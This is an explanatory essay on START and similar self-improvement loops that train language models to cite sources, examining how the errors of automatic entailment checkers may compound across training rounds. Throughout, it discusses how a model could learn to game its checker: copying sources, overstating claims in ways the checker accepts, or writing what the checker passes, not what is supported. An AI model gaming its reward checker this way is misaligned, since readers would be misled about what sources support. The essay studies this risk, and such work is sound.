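# Whether self-improvement loops for citation compound the errors of their automatic checkers

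## How does a language model teach itself to cite sources?

Many systems that answer questions with a language model cite passages so that readers can check each statement. Training a model to cite well requires examples of well-cited answers, which are expensive because someone has to read the passages and confirm that they support the text. Some researchers therefore have the model make its own examples. The model writes cited answers, an automatic checker keeps those whose citations appear to support the text, and the model trains on the answers that were kept. START, a system from 2024, runs three rounds of this generating, filtering and retraining.

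Such a loop depends on what "support" means. Suppose an answer states that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites a passage. If the passage reports both benefits, it gives full support. If it reports only the cardiovascular benefit, it gives partial support. A passage about the spread of bicycle lanes gives no support, even though it shares a subject and some vocabulary with the sentence (topical overlap).

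Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) used the cycling example and these three classes in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, where people graded the citations of four commercial search engines. They count support as partial when a passage supports part of the statement and either omits or contradicts the rest. They also point out that two passages, one on the heart and one on cholesterol, can together give full support even if neither does alone.

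A passage can support a statement without stating it explicitly. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing for support by putting "According to P" in front of the statement, where P is the source, and asking whether an ordinary listener would agree. In the paper's example, a passage gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the date of his first solo album as November 1968. According to that passage, Harrison was 25 when the album came out, though the passage never mentions his age. The test does not check whether the passage itself is correct, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to other measures, such as the quality of the source.

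### Entailment models and the ALCE measures

Checking support by hand is too slow for thousands of answers, so researchers usually rely on an entailment model, which is trained to predict whether one text follows from another. This task is also called natural language inference (NLI). The input is a premise and a hypothesis. In the standard version, the premise can entail the hypothesis, contradict it or do neither. Entailment here is looser than in logic. A premise entails a hypothesis if a person who read the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true. For citation, the cited passages are the premise and the statement is the hypothesis.

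START's checker is an entailment model called TRUE. The name comes from *TRUE*, a 2022 study by Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues that compared 12 automatic measures of factual consistency on 11 datasets with human labels. Like the "According to P" test, the study counts a text as consistent if it agrees with its source, even if both are false. Honovich and colleagues trained the study's entailment model on a dataset called Adversarial NLI, but the model START downloads was trained on six others (SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, SciTail, PAWS and VitaminC), so the study's accuracy figures do not necessarily apply to it. Both are 11-billion-parameter versions of T5, a Google language model. The downloadable model returns 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 if it does not, with no output for partial support.

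*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the list of six datasets, and it introduces ALCE, a widely used benchmark built around the same model. ALCE treats each sentence of an answer as a statement and allows it up to three citations, each to a 100-word passage. The checker's verdict, written φ(premise, hypothesis), is either 1 or 0, and three measures are based on it.

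- *Citation recall* belongs to statements. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and φ returns 1 for all its cited passages joined together. Otherwise it scores 0. The answer's recall is the average over its statements.
- *Citation precision* belongs to citations. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not support the statement alone and the statement's other citations still support it when that passage is gone. A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and precision is the average over all citations.
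- *Citation F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are:

$$F_1 = 2\cdot\frac{\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose an answer has two sentences. The first is the sentence on cycling, which cites one passage on the heart and one on cholesterol. The second cites a single passage that does not support it. Only the first sentence is supported, so recall is 1/2. Neither cycling passage is irrelevant, because the sentence would lose its support without either one, so two of the three citations count and precision is 2/3. F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57.

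Because the checker has no verdict for partial support, it can count useful citations as irrelevant. If the cycling sentence also cited a third passage that, like the first, covers only the heart, the statement would still be supported if either heart passage were removed. Since neither supports the whole statement alone, both would count as irrelevant. The sentence's precision would fall to 1/3, although each passage supports part of it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the flaw, but they knew of no model that could recognize partial support and got poor results when they prompted ChatGPT to do it.

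Copying also easily raises citation scores. Gao and colleagues used the first retrieved passage as the whole answer and cited that passage as its source. Citation recall and precision were both 99.4 percent, but fluency and correctness scores dropped. A model trained only to raise its citation scores could learn to copy in this way, which is one reason to reward completeness as well, as START does.

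### START's warm-up

In *Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried to improve a model's citations without human labels or copying a stronger model's answers. They started with the 13-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Such a model seldom produces a well-cited answer, so almost none of its answers pass a filter. When they skipped the warm-up, 3.24 percent of the sampled answers passed in the first round, compared with 42.5 percent when they included it.

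The warm-up gets its examples by working backwards from the answer to the sources:

1. The model answers a question from memory, in at most five statements and without citations.
2. It splits the answer into atomic claims, each a distinct piece of information.
3. The claims go into groups at random.
4. For each group, the model writes a document with a title that discusses the claims in it. The prompt asks for 100 words. Documents written for other questions join the set as distractors.
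5. Each statement in the original answer receives citations to the documents that grew out of its claims.

Suppose the question is what cycling does for health. The model writes that it improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and adds in a second sentence that it strengthens the legs. These three claims are randomly split into groups, which might put cardiovascular health and leg strength in one group and cholesterol in the other. The model then writes a document to support each group, so nobody has to search for evidence. The first sentence cites both documents, and the second sentence cites only the first document. The random grouping forces the answer to draw on several sources.

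Huang and colleagues made 5,000 such examples, with questions from a dataset based on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They then checked the examples with TRUE, which classified 92.3 percent of the statements as fully supported by the cited documents and 94.1 percent as having no irrelevant citation. These figures are respectable for a 13-billion-parameter model, but they depend on TRUE's accuracy. The remaining 7.7 percent could be statements whose documents left out a claim or well-supported statements that TRUE wrongly rejected, and the 92.3 percent could include statements that it should have rejected.

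The model next trains on a fifth of these examples for two epochs, or passes through the data. This stage is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the cited answer given the question and the documents. Huang and colleagues kept this training short so that the model would not overfit and would still give varied answers in later rounds. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, classes START with methods that write first and look for evidence afterwards. That describes the warm-up well, but in later rounds the model has the documents in its prompt when it writes.

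### What happens in a round

Each round begins with rejection sampling, which means generating many answers and training only on those that a checker accepts or ranks highest. The technique was already common in mathematics. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sampled up to 100 solutions per problem, threw out those with a wrong final answer or a faulty calculation, and fine-tuned on the distinct solutions that remained. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.9 to 41.7 percent. Because the filter had an answer key, a solution could pass with bad reasoning but not with a wrong final number, however it was worded. Citation has no such key, so START uses TRUE to judge whether a passage supports a newly worded sentence.

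For every question in the synthetic dataset, the model writes several candidate answers with the documents in front of it. Three scores grade each candidate. The first is for attributability:

$$\text{AttrScore} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\text{Entail}(\text{Docs},\ \text{statement}_i)$$

S is the number of statements in the answer, and Entail is 1 if TRUE classifies statement *i* as entailed by the documents it cites, and 0 otherwise. AttrScore is thus the share of statements that pass this check, which is the same as ALCE's citation recall apart from notation.

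The score for robustness concerns distraction:

$$\text{RobustScore} = \frac{P(\text{answer, given the question and the relevant documents})}{P(\text{answer, given the question and all documents})}$$

The numerator is the probability that the model assigns to the answer when it sees the question with only the relevant documents. The denominator is the same probability when the model sees the full set, including distractors. A ratio of 2 means that the distractors halve the answer's probability. Huang and colleagues describe a value near 1 as ideal, since the distractors then make almost no difference.

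Completeness is the last of the three:

$$\text{CompreScore} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\text{Entail}(\text{claim}_i,\ y)$$

C is the number of claims in the reference answer, which the model wrote from memory in the warm-up, and Entail is 1 if the candidate y covers claim *i*. The score rewards a candidate for gathering information spread across several documents. Without it, a short, safe sentence could outrank a full answer.

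The combined reward is:

$$\text{Reward} = \mathbb{I}(\text{AttrScore}=1)\times\frac{\text{CompreScore}}{\text{RobustScore}}$$

The indicator 𝕀 is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An answer therefore counts only if every statement in it passes the checker, so one with four passing statements out of five scores the same as one with none. If each statement independently had a 90 percent chance of passing, a two-statement answer would pass 81 percent of the time and a five-statement answer only 59 percent. Because the score depends on TRUE's output, an unsupported statement that TRUE accepts doesn't disqualify an answer, but a supported statement that it rejects does.

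Dividing by RobustScore is a little strange. A candidate with a ratio of 0.5 scores twice as high as one at the supposed ideal of 1, so the formula as written favors answers that the distractors make *more* probable. It is hard to say how much this mattered in practice. The division applies only to candidates that have already passed the checker, TRUE, so it can change their order but cannot restore an answer that TRUE rejected.

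Huang and colleagues require a CompreScore of at least 0.8 as well as a perfect AttrScore, and fine-tune the model for three epochs on the top-ranked candidates. They argue that this alone mostly teaches the model how a cited answer looks, such as where the citation marks go, and that the weaker candidates contain finer information about what separates good citation from bad. Learning from those weaker candidates requires preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers to favor the one with the better score.

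The method is DPO, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For a prompt with a preferred answer y⁺ and a dispreferred answer y⁻, the quantity to minimize is:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y^{+})-\hat r(y^{-})\big),\qquad \hat r(y)=\beta\,\big[\log p_{\text{new}}(y)-\log p_{\text{old}}(y)\big]$$

Here p_new(y) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y after the prompt, and p_old(y) is the probability under a frozen reference copy. The score r̂ is positive if y is more probable under the model than under the copy, and negative if it is less probable. The function σ turns the difference between the two answers' scores into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the copy. Training widens the gap between the scores of the preferred and dispreferred answers, and its updates are largest for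 pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

In START, the frozen copy is the model after the round's fine-tuning, and the preferred answer is always the top-ranked candidate. It is paired with a candidate that either has good citations but covers too little, or covers enough but has poor citations. The round ends with one more epoch of training on these pairs, and the next round samples new candidates from the updated model. Huang and colleagues report that the pass rate, the share of sampled answers that the checker accepts, reached 95.9 percent in the third round.

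Huang and colleagues use TRUE, an off-the-shelf entailment model, and never retrain it. Its outputs determine which candidates are eligible for fine-tuning and which serve as bad examples in DPO. If it wrongly accepts a statement, fine-tuning makes the answer containing it more probable, and if it wrongly rejects one, DPO can make a sound answer less probable. The researchers also use TRUE to compute the citation scores in their evaluation, and they list the dependence on an outside entailment model among START's limitations.

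### Support without truth

The model itself writes the documents in the training data. Suppose that in the warm-up it writes that cycling cures short-sightedness. The claim goes into a group, the model writes a document that discusses the cure, and the answer cites that document. TRUE then correctly accepts the citation, because the document does support the statement. No step in START checks whether the claim is true. CompreScore even slightly favours the false claim, since it is part of the reference answer and a candidate that leaves it out scores lower for completeness.

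START aims to teach a model to stay with its documents, which the model can practice on invented ones. Huang and colleagues tested it on documents from Wikipedia and the web. Still, the frameworks for judging support assume that someone else has vouched for the source, and nobody has vouched for the documents in START's training data. A rising pass rate is therefore evidence only about whether citations support the statements, and only to the extent that TRUE, the automatic checker, judges support correctly. The checker makes an error, called a false acceptance, when it passes a statement that the citation does not fully support. Passing an untrue statement that the citation fully supports does not count as a checker error.

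*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the entailment model by taking the training signal from the language model itself. It measures how far the probability of a statement falls when the cited sentences are deleted from the context, and how well it holds up when only those sentences are kept. The reward adds the two effects, which equals the log-probability of the statement given only the cited sentences minus its log-probability given the rest of the context. The method scores up to ten candidate citations per statement and uses the highest-scoring ones in the preferred answers for a relative of DPO. This removes TRUE's mistakes from training, but the reward measures which sentences led the model to write the statement, not whether they support it. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false as a result, citing that sentence would still score well. The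 method also leaves the statement's wording unchanged when it picks citations, so it can find a better passage for an overstated claim but cannot tone the claim down.

Most recent work instead relies more heavily on automatic checkers. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning against automatic checks as the dominant method for tasks where such checks exist. It treats citation in "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long answers, as a strong test case. The checker for these systems is typically a general language model with written instructions. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), such a checker grades whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer. A separate penalty for irrelevant citations keeps the model from citing everything it retrieved.

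Written instructions can let a checker mark a statement as partially supported, which TRUE cannot do, but they also determine what counts as partial support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) counts a statement as fully supported if the passage backs "most information" in it, whereas Liu and colleagues required the passage to back all of it. Under the looser wording, a checker that follows its instructions exactly may give full marks to a long sentence with one invented detail.

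Gao and colleagues in effect ran the first half of one START round, selecting answers without retraining the model. They sampled four ChatGPT answers per question, kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall, and had people grade the answers to a sample of 100 questions. On a dataset of ambiguous factual questions, recall rose from 75.3 to 83.9 percent according to the checker and from 74.7 to 79.3 percent according to the human graders. The selected answers were better cited, but nearly half of the checker's gain did not appear in the human grades. On the Reddit questions the gains were closer, at 10.2 points by the checker and 8.9 by the graders. The sample is too small for the exact gaps to mean much, but the checker showed the larger gain on both datasets, as one would expect when the same model selects the answers and scores them.

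START repeats this selection three times and trains on the results each time, so an answer that TRUE wrongly accepts in one round becomes a training example for the next. Some false acceptances are presumably due to chance. Others may come from a kind of error that TRUE consistently accepts, and because TRUE never changes, it will still accept that kind of error in the third round.

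## Which unsupported citations do automatic checkers accept?

A blind spot is a kind of error that a checker consistently accepts. A checker may accept a citation when the cited passage is only about the same subject as the statement (topical overlap), when the statement paraphrases the passage as a stronger claim (paraphrase laundering), or when the passage supports only part of the statement (partial support). Researchers have measured topical overlap fairly well and partial support mostly indirectly. Checkers plausibly miss paraphrase laundering, but the evidence is a few individual cases.

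The *blind-spot rate* is the share of unsupported statements that a checker accepts, counting partially supported statements as unsupported. The *false-rejection rate* is the share of fully supported statements that it rejects. Accuracy combines the two kinds of error and can make a useless checker look good. If 10 percent of statements are unsupported, a checker that accepts everything is 90 percent accurate but has a blind-spot rate of 100 percent.

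### Topical overlap

Suppose an answer states that cycling to work lowers blood pressure and cites this passage: "Researchers measured the blood pressure of 300 adults who had started cycling to work. They will publish the results next year." The passage contains every word of "cycling to work lowers blood pressure" except "lowers", but it doesn't support the statement because it includes no results.

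An entailment model can accept an unsupported claim that reuses its source's words. In the text pairs used for training, a hypothesis that follows from the premise tends to reuse its words, so a model can score well just by tracking overlap. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested for this shortcut with HANS, a test set in which every hypothesis uses only words from its premise and half of the hypotheses do not follow. For example, "the cyclist behind the bus stopped" does not entail "the bus stopped". Models trained on MNLI, a standard dataset, labeled most of the HANS pairs as entailment, so they scored far below chance on the half that did not follow. Adding similar pairs to the training data removed most of the error.

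It is unclear how far this applies to TRUE, START's checker. Two of its six training datasets target the shortcut. PAWS contains pairs of sentences that use nearly the same words but often differ in meaning, and VitaminC pairs a claim with nearly identical passages that differ in whether they support it. TRUE should therefore handle single sentences better than the models of 2019 did. But a 100-word passage is more likely to share words with a claim by chance, and HANS does not test passages of that length.

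*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement. It tested AttrScore, a 3-billion-parameter checker unrelated to START's score of the same name, which gives each citation a probability of support. The probability averaged 0.20 when a statement was paired with an irrelevant passage from the right scientific paper. It averaged 0.50 for on-topic passages that failed to support their claims, taken from SciFact, a dataset in which people had labeled whether passages support scientific claims. A cutoff that accepted only 10 percent of the irrelevant passages would have accepted 63 percent of the on-topic ones.

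In SciFact, claims share about as many words with passages that refute them as with passages that support them, so counting shared words would not have helped tell the two groups apart. The checker did separate them to some extent, since it gave supporting passages an average score of 0.83.

START's distractor documents come from other questions, so TRUE should easily reject citations to them. A citation to the wrong one of two documents written for the same question is harder to detect.

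A passage can overlap most with a statement it contradicts, since the two may differ only in a number or a name. In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) labeled 242 examples from New Bing, Microsoft's search engine with a chat model. They then had GPT-4 judge whether each source supported the statement, contradicted it or lacked the information to settle it. GPT-4 was right about 85 percent of the time, but its F1 was only 45 percent for contradictions, compared with 87 and 90 percent for the other two classes. The checkers in the study mostly mistook contradictions for support. In one example, the answer put the average salary of a software engineer at Amazon at $131,930, while the source gave $132,147. GPT-4 accepted the citation because the figures were close.

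A general language model may also accept a citation because the statement is true and common in its training data, even if the cited passage doesn't support it. Yue and colleagues suspect that this explains some of GPT-4's errors. They also warn that using GPT-4 to check text from New Bing, which ran on GPT-4, may have skewed the results.

Some scoring rules reward topical overlap by design. The checker for ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for systems that write research reports, normally reads excerpts from the cited sources. According to *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), it can still award half credit when only a source's title is available, though a title rarely establishes more than the source's topic.

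### Paraphrase laundering

Take a passage that reads: "Among 2,000 Danish office workers, those who cycled to work reported less back pain, and exercise may explain the difference." A model could reword it in several ways that go too far:

- "Exercise explains why Danish office workers who cycle to work report less back pain" drops the hedge.
- "People who cycle to work report less back pain" widens the scope from Danish office workers to everyone.
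- "Cycling to work reduces back pain among Danish office workers" turns a correlation into a cause.

Each sentence stays close to the source in wording and subject, and the error comes down to a word or two.

Part of the difficulty is that the training datasets count a hypothesis as entailed if it is most likely true. Someone who reads that exercise "may explain" a difference could reasonably conclude that it probably does. An answer that says exercise explains the difference could therefore be correctly labeled "entailed" by the dataset's standard, even though it overstates its source. A checker also has to tolerate rewording, because an answer that never rewords its sources is just a copy of them.

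A language model used as a checker can accept an unsupported citation by inferring what the source doesn't say. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) examines 321 errors by GPT-3.5, which had explained its reasoning before each verdict. In one case, the source described a man who had apparently led the Party and then "fell out of favor with the regime". GPT-3.5 accepted the statement that he became a traitor, reasoning that falling out of favor fits with becoming a traitor. A checker can also accept a statement that is broader than its source. In an example from Yue and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted New Bing's statement about what people in the early 1800s believed about ketchup, although the source reported one doctor's claims for a tomato remedy.

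Both studies tried to count errors of this general type. Li and colleagues attributed 66 percent of the 321 errors to insensitivity to fine detail. Within that group, 43 percent of GPT-3.5's wrong acceptances involved overlooking a detail of the statement, and 41 percent involved an unjustified inference. Yue and colleagues attributed 30.6 percent of GPT-4's errors to fine detail.

But these categories also include wrong dates, names and numbers, and neither study gives a rate for dropped hedges, widened scope or invented causes. It would not be difficult to test these directly by taking fully supported statements, making one such change to each, and counting how many the checker still accepts. Without such a test, the claim that checkers tend to miss paraphrase laundering rests on the definition of entailment and a few examples, mostly from old models.

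### Partial support

A citation may support only part of a sentence that joins two facts with "and". Suppose an answer states that cycling to work lowers blood pressure and improves sleep, but the cited passage reports only the effect on blood pressure. TRUE should return 0, because the passage does not establish the whole sentence. But it gives a single verdict without checking each half separately, so it may accept the sentence because much of it matches the passage. A language model that follows loose instructions, such as those in *DEEPRUBRIC*, can accept the sentence and still be applying those instructions correctly.

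Hwang and colleagues had experts recheck the citation verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model that serves as the checker in ScholarQA-CS2. The experts and the checker agreed 69 percent of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75 percent of the time on which citations supported it at least in part. When they disagreed, the checker was usually more lenient. The lower agreement on full support would be expected if the checker overlooks unsupported parts of claims, but a six-point gap is weak evidence of this. Many of the disagreements involved reports from one system, Elicit, and agreement rose to 75 and 81 percent when those reports were excluded.

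If the checker correctly rejects the sentence on blood pressure and sleep, ALCE's precision measure gives the passage on blood pressure a 0, the same score as an unrelated passage, because the sentence lacks full support. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) object in *CiteEval* that the passage scores 0 even if no better source exists, although a reader would find the citation more useful than none.

An obvious remedy is to split each sentence into smaller claims before checking it. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WebCiteS*, trained a separate model to do this and used an entailment model to check each claim against each source. On Chinese summaries with citations added by people, the checker recovered 74.5 percent of the human citations without splitting and 82.3 percent with it. In both cases, 77.7 percent of the checker's citations matched human ones. Presumably most of the additional citations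 were to sources that supported only part of a sentence.

Splitting also introduces errors. The splitter preserved the full content of about 92 percent of sentences, as measured by the entailment model. If it drops the unsupported half of a sentence, the checker checks only the remaining half and may accept it as fully supported.

START already uses atomic claims to score completeness, but for attributability it gives TRUE each statement whole.

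No study here separately reports how often checkers accept citations that only partially support a claim, usually because the labels don't distinguish them. ExpertQA, Malaviya and colleagues' dataset of expert-graded answers, puts partial and incomplete support under one label, and *AttributionBench* reduces everything to "attributable" or "not attributable". Their error rates therefore mix partial support with every other kind of unsupported citation.

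### Error rates across all kinds of error

*AttributionBench* combines human-labeled statements and sources from seven datasets. Its test sets hold 3,296 pairs, and in half of them the source supports the statement. Li and colleagues report false acceptances and false rejections as shares of all pairs. Because each kind of error can occur in only half the pairs, doubling these figures gives the blind-spot rate and the false-rejection rate. The table gives both rates for TRUE and for GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, neither of which was trained further on this benchmark.

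| Dataset | Origin of the statements | TRUE: accepts unsupported | TRUE: rejects supported | GPT-4: accepts unsupported | GPT-4: rejects supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 36% | 55% | 53% | 28% |
| Stanford-GenSearch | Commercial search engines | 32% | 31% | 39% | 17% |
| AttributedQA | Answers to factual questions | 16% | 14% | 20% | 16% |
| LFQA | Long answers to Reddit questions | 2% | 36% | 30% | 10% |
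| BEGIN | Dialogue | 10% | 17% | 37% | 7% |
| AttrEval-GenSearch | New Bing | 5% | 41% | 16% | 17% |
| HAGRID | Answers to search questions | 29% | 14% | 37% | 10% |

TRUE accepted fewer unsupported statements than GPT-4 did on all seven datasets, but rejected more supported ones on six. This is somewhat reassuring about START's choice of checker. TRUE did best on Reddit questions, the kind that START trains on, though that result rests on only 84 unsupported statements, of which it accepted two. On the search-engine answers that Liu and colleagues graded, it accepted about a third of the unsupported statements. The rate at which a checker accepts unsupported statements therefore depends on the kind of text as well as the checker, so a rate measured on a benchmark may not hold in a training loop.

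Some of these errors may not come from the checkers themselves. Li and colleagues traced about 27 percent of the GPT-3.5 errors they examined to mismatched information. The human graders had often seen a whole web page, while the checker was given only an excerpt. In some cases the excerpt was not enough to justify the human label, and in others the label itself was wrong.

Stricter instructions mostly reduce one type of error while increasing the other. When Li and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to check every factual detail, the balance between false acceptances and false rejections changed more than accuracy improved. Reasoning step by step had a similar effect on GPT-4, although the result was better overall. On the search-engine answers, it cut the false-acceptance rate from 66 to 39 percent but raised the false-rejection rate from 7 to 17 percent.

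Newer checkers show the same trade-off between accepting unsupported claims and rejecting supported ones. Goo and colleagues tested five on 208 pairs from SciFact. AttrScore accepted 46 percent of the unsupported claims and rejected 10 percent of the supported ones. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, accepted 8 percent and rejected 54 percent. The strictest, an entailment model based on DeBERTa, accepted 3 percent and rejected 75 percent. These three checkers were about equally good at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones, so the differences come largely from how much support each one requires before accepting a claim. GPT-4o was strict here, while GPT-4 was lenient in *AttributionBench*, which suggests that how lenient language models are as checkers depends partly on the instructions and the test data.

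Goo and colleagues ran the five checkers on the same set of machine-written research answers, and the checkers flagged from about 3 to about 18 percent of the citations as unsupported. The three checkers whose individual verdicts they compared mostly disagreed about which citations to flag. When any one of them flagged a set of citations, another checker accepted 60 to 80 percent of that set. Two loops that used different checkers would therefore keep different errors in their training data, even if their pass rates were the same.

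People also differ in how they judge citations. Hwang and colleagues asked experts to compare reports by how well the citations supported their claims. Experts who graded answers to questions near their field agreed with the checker 63 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for experts who had written the questions from their own research. The samples are small, but Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know the literature well expect more support from a source. If so, a blind-spot rate based on less specialized graders' judgments may be too low for technical subjects.

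*CiteEval* asked people to rate citations from 1 to 5, taking into account things like missing evidence, redundancy and the credibility of the source. Xu and colleagues compared these ratings with automatic measures on 1,000 answers. ALCE's citation recall correlated at 0.41 with the ratings of individual statements. A similar measure with GPT-4o as the checker reached 0.61, and their own measure, which also takes into account the passages that an answer did not cite, reached 0.73. These correlations show how much of what people want from a citation lies outside START's reward, but they are not error rates. For example, TRUE would be right to accept a science-fiction film script that fully supports a statement about inertia, even though a person might prefer a physics book.

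The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and may make fewer of these errors. TRUE is older than both, and a loop that uses it is still subject to all of its errors.

### False rejections and copying

Automatic checkers often err more by rejecting good citations than by accepting unsupported ones. In *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) had experts from 32 fields write questions and grade the answers of six systems. When the automatic checker TRUE accepted a citation, the experts agreed 88 percent of the time, but TRUE rejected 62 percent of the citations that the experts considered complete.

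In one of these cases, a statement recommended baking soda or calcium carbonate to raise the pH of acidic water. The passage explained that alkalis raise pH and named baking soda but not calcium carbonate. The experts knew that calcium carbonate is an alkali and accepted the citation, while TRUE rejected it. A strict reader might also reject it. In another case, a statement listed several signs of fetal death that show up on X-rays and similar scans, and drew on two sources. The experts accepted this too, but TRUE did not.

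TRUE could have 88 percent precision and still accept many of the bad citations it checks, because precision also depends on how many of the citations are bad. In the *AttributionBench* sample from the same dataset, where half the statements lack support, only about 56 percent of the statements TRUE accepted were supported. At those error rates, precision would reach 88 percent if about 85 percent of the statements had full support. The two studies may also have handled long sources differently. Malaviya and colleagues cut sources that were too long for TRUE to the two sentences with the highest entailment scores, which could leave out evidence spread over several sentences.

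Training the checker on expert labels makes it less strict, but can also make it accept more unsupported citations. When Malaviya and colleagues fine-tuned TRUE on part of ExpertQA, its recall rose from 38 to 91 percent and its precision fell from 88 to 82 percent. If both versions graded the same statements, the number of false acceptances almost quadrupled, because the fine-tuned version accepts far more citations. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned TRUE on their own training set, its false-rejection rate on ExpertQA also fell, from 55 to 23 percent, while its blind-spot rate rose from 36 to 60 percent. On the search-engine answers, though, both error rates fell.

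False rejections matter to a loop if they fall mostly on a particular way of writing, and there are signs that they do. If they were random, the loop would lose some good answers but could sample more. In ExpertQA, TRUE accepted 74 percent of the well-supported statements from a system that wrote its answers with Google search results in the prompt, but only 17 percent from a system that wrote from memory and looked for sources afterwards. Text written from a passage tends to keep the passage's wording, which may be why TRUE accepted it more often. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Bing Chat also writes from search results and TRUE accepted only 26 percent of its well-supported statements.

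Suppose a checker accepts 95 percent of sentences copied from a source and 50 percent of equally well-supported sentences in new words. Since START requires every statement to pass, a three-sentence answer would pass 86 percent of the time if copied and 12.5 percent if reworded. Fine-tuning on the answers that pass would teach the model to stay close to the wording of its sources. Preference optimization could strengthen this effect by using well-supported reworded answers as negative examples.

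Xu and colleagues found that 13 percent of the statements in their benchmark drew on something other than the retrieved passages, such as the question, earlier sentences of the answer or the model's general knowledge. For example, a sentence that calculates a result from earlier figures needs no citation, but one such sentence can also disqualify an answer in START.

Checkers may also misjudge sentences that depend on their neighbors. If a sentence begins with "It", TRUE judges it without the context that shows what "It" refers to. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, removed citation marks from explanations and asked people to find the sentences that should cite a given passage. Language models came closer to the human answers than entailment models, which judged each sentence separately. A loop that uses an entailment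 model as its checker may therefore favor answers whose sentences stand alone and repeat their subject.

Copying is a different kind of failure from false acceptance, because a copied sentence is fully supported and keeps the hedges and scope of the original. A loop that drifted toward copying would produce better citations but worse answers, with less synthesis of several sources. A strict checker therefore carries its own risk. It lets fewer unsupported statements into the training data, but it also puts more pressure on the model to copy instead of using its own words.

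A version of mT5 that Deng and colleagues fine-tuned had the highest share of sentences supported by its input documents, at 90.3 percent. They attributed this mainly to its tendency to copy the input, and its summaries matched the content of the human ones less well than those of most other fine-tuned models. It was trained on summaries that people had edited, and no checker chose the examples, so this result does not prove that filtering causes copying. START's completeness score would not necessarily prevent copying, because a copied sentence can cover a claim in the reference answer as well as a reworded one.

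## What do the published results of self-taught citation show?

START's citation scores rose in every round on all three datasets that Huang and colleagues tested. But TRUE, the checker that selected the training answers, also computed these scores, so they could have risen because the model cited better or only because it learned to write what TRUE accepts. Answer quality, human grades and the results of similar loops provide some evidence about which happened.

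### START's scores by round

The three datasets are ASQA (948 ambiguous factual questions), ELI5 (1,000 questions from Reddit) and StrategyQA (490 yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning). Each has its own measure of answer quality. For ASQA it is exact match, the share of the correct short answers that appear word for word in the model's answer. For ELI5 it is claim recall, the share of each question's three reference claims that the answer covers. For StrategyQA it is accuracy, the share of yes-or-no answers that are correct.

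| Stage | ASQA: citation F1 | ASQA: exact match | ELI5: citation F1 | ELI5: claim recall | StrategyQA: citation F1 | StrategyQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After warm-up | 23.5 | 39.2 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 9.5 | 61.2 |
| Round 1 | 72.0 | 42.2 | 48.9 | 11.3 | 46.4 | 73.4 |
| Round 2 | 78.5 | 42.9 | 65.3 | 10.0 | 53.0 | 72.7 |
| Round 3 | 80.0 | 44.2 | 65.6 | 9.6 | 58.2 | 69.6 |

Most of the improvement in citations came in round 1, and it depended heavily on TRUE's verdicts. Training on the unfiltered synthetic examples for up to ten epochs gave worse citations than a single round of the loop. Much of the improvement came from preference optimization. Without it, citation F1 on ASQA reached only 44.6 in round 1 and 57.0 in round 3.

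The pass rate rose from 42.5 to 90.2 to 95.9 percent, but this is weak evidence of how well the model cites real sources, because the model wrote the documents itself. Each round samples answers before training, so the 42.5 percent is for the model that had only been through the warm-up. On real ASQA documents, TRUE accepted only 23.2 percent of that model's statements, even though a single statement passes more easily than a whole answer. The invented documents are apparently much easier to cite, perhaps because the model wrote each one around the claims it has to support.

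Round 3 gives slight evidence that the model was not getting better at finding wording that TRUE wrongly accepts. If it had been, the share of statements that TRUE accepted should have kept rising. That share hardly changed on ASQA (76.1 to 76.2 percent) and fell on ELI5 (65.6 to 62.4 percent), while F1 rose on both because citation precision improved. On StrategyQA, however, the share rose from 51.9 to 60.0 percent.

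Results on the quality measures are mixed. Exact match on ASQA rose by 5 points after the warm-up, and TRUE's errors cannot have inflated this score because it only compares strings. StrategyQA accuracy fell by 3.8 points between rounds 1 and 3, but the fall may well be chance. It amounts to only 19 questions, and accuracy kept rising in the two reduced versions of START, one without the warm-up and one without preference optimization.

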